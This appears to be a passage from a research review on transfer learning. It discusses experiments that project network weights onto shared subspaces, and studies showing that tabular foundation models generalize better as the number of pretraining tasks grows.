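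Projection also starts with a model that has already learned the new task. It shows that a few coefficients can describe the finished model, but not that a few examples are enough to find them. In an experiment closer to the theory's two-stage procedure, Kaushik and colleagues fixed directions taken from four or five vision transformers and trained only the coefficients for a new task. This cut the number of trainable weights from 86 million to about 10,000. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.1% for classifying food and from 98.8% to 90.1% for classifying flowers.

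Projecting five ResNet-50 networks onto a subspace found from the same five also reduced accuracy unevenly. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on satellite images but by 9.7 on pet breeds. We would expect this pattern if some tasks needed directions that the others rarely used. However, five networks are too few to estimate a subspace well, which could also explain the pattern.

The study plots how much a layer's weights vary along each direction. These plots are its closest counterpart to the eigenvalues of the task covariance, although those eigenvalues describe heads on known features. The variation falls steeply after the first few directions, which Kaushik and colleagues take as evidence that a small subspace is enough. In the theory, a steep fall also means that tasks use the later directions weakly, so transfer to a target task that depends on them is more likely to fail.

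*Position* (2026), which proposes using generative models to produce network weights, describes the evidence for such subspaces as "still preliminary". *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the features that different networks compute from the same images. In a control, untrained networks shared features far more often than expected by chance, though these features were very different from those of trained networks. Some common structure can therefore come from architecture and image statistics, without any learning from tasks.

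### The number of tasks in tabular pretraining

Tabular data can be used to test transfer between a source and a target that may share no input features. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 transformers from scratch, each on a single table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. At test time, each network learned a new table in context from labelled rows.

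One table can supply many source tasks. The training procedure picks a column for the network to predict and a random subset of the other columns as inputs. A table with 20 columns allows about ten million such combinations, however many rows it has.

The number of columns was by far the best predictor of how well a table worked for pretraining, while the number of rows had almost no predictive value. To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of columns, Shaheen and colleagues kept several tables unchanged and limited how many combinations the network could train on. With five tasks, performance on new datasets was barely better than guessing, but it became good as the number of tasks rose to tens of thousands. Because the tables stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the number of tasks caused the improvement.

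The result resembles the bounds for randomly drawn tasks, where more examples per task cannot replace more tasks. The resemblance is loose because tasks from one table reuse the same rows and columns, so they are not independent. The experiment also doesn't separate the number of tasks from their diversity, since each added task also adds a different relationship to learn. In the in-context regression experiments, by contrast, many tasks from a narrow region did not help with tasks outside it.

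A table that was poor on its own could still be useful in a mixture, as Shaheen and colleagues confirmed on a collection of 1,732 tables. Keeping only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns removed useful variety and reduced the share of variance explained on regression tasks from 0.815 to 0.789. Removing nearly duplicate columns, and then skipping tables left with fewer than five columns, discarded repetitive tasks and raised the share to 0.828.

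The tabular results are hard to explain by shared input features. A network trained only on images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column, predicted Californian house prices well, even though no combination of pixels corresponds to a fact about a house. Fine-tuning from useful initial weights cannot explain the result either, because the weights stay fixed at test time.

Shaheen and colleagues propose that the networks instead learn a general procedure for finding labelled rows that resemble a new row and combining their labels. In their experiments, networks that were better at retrieving the right rows also predicted better, and forcing a network to behave more like a nearest-neighbour method had little effect on its performance. Such a procedure would also explain why pretraining on a table from the target's own domain brought no advantage on average, although Galan-Cuenca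 and colleagues found an advantage in pretraining on the target's own image dataset. An image network has to learn which visual features to compare, whereas a tabular network can learn how to compare rows from almost any table that contains enough different tasks.
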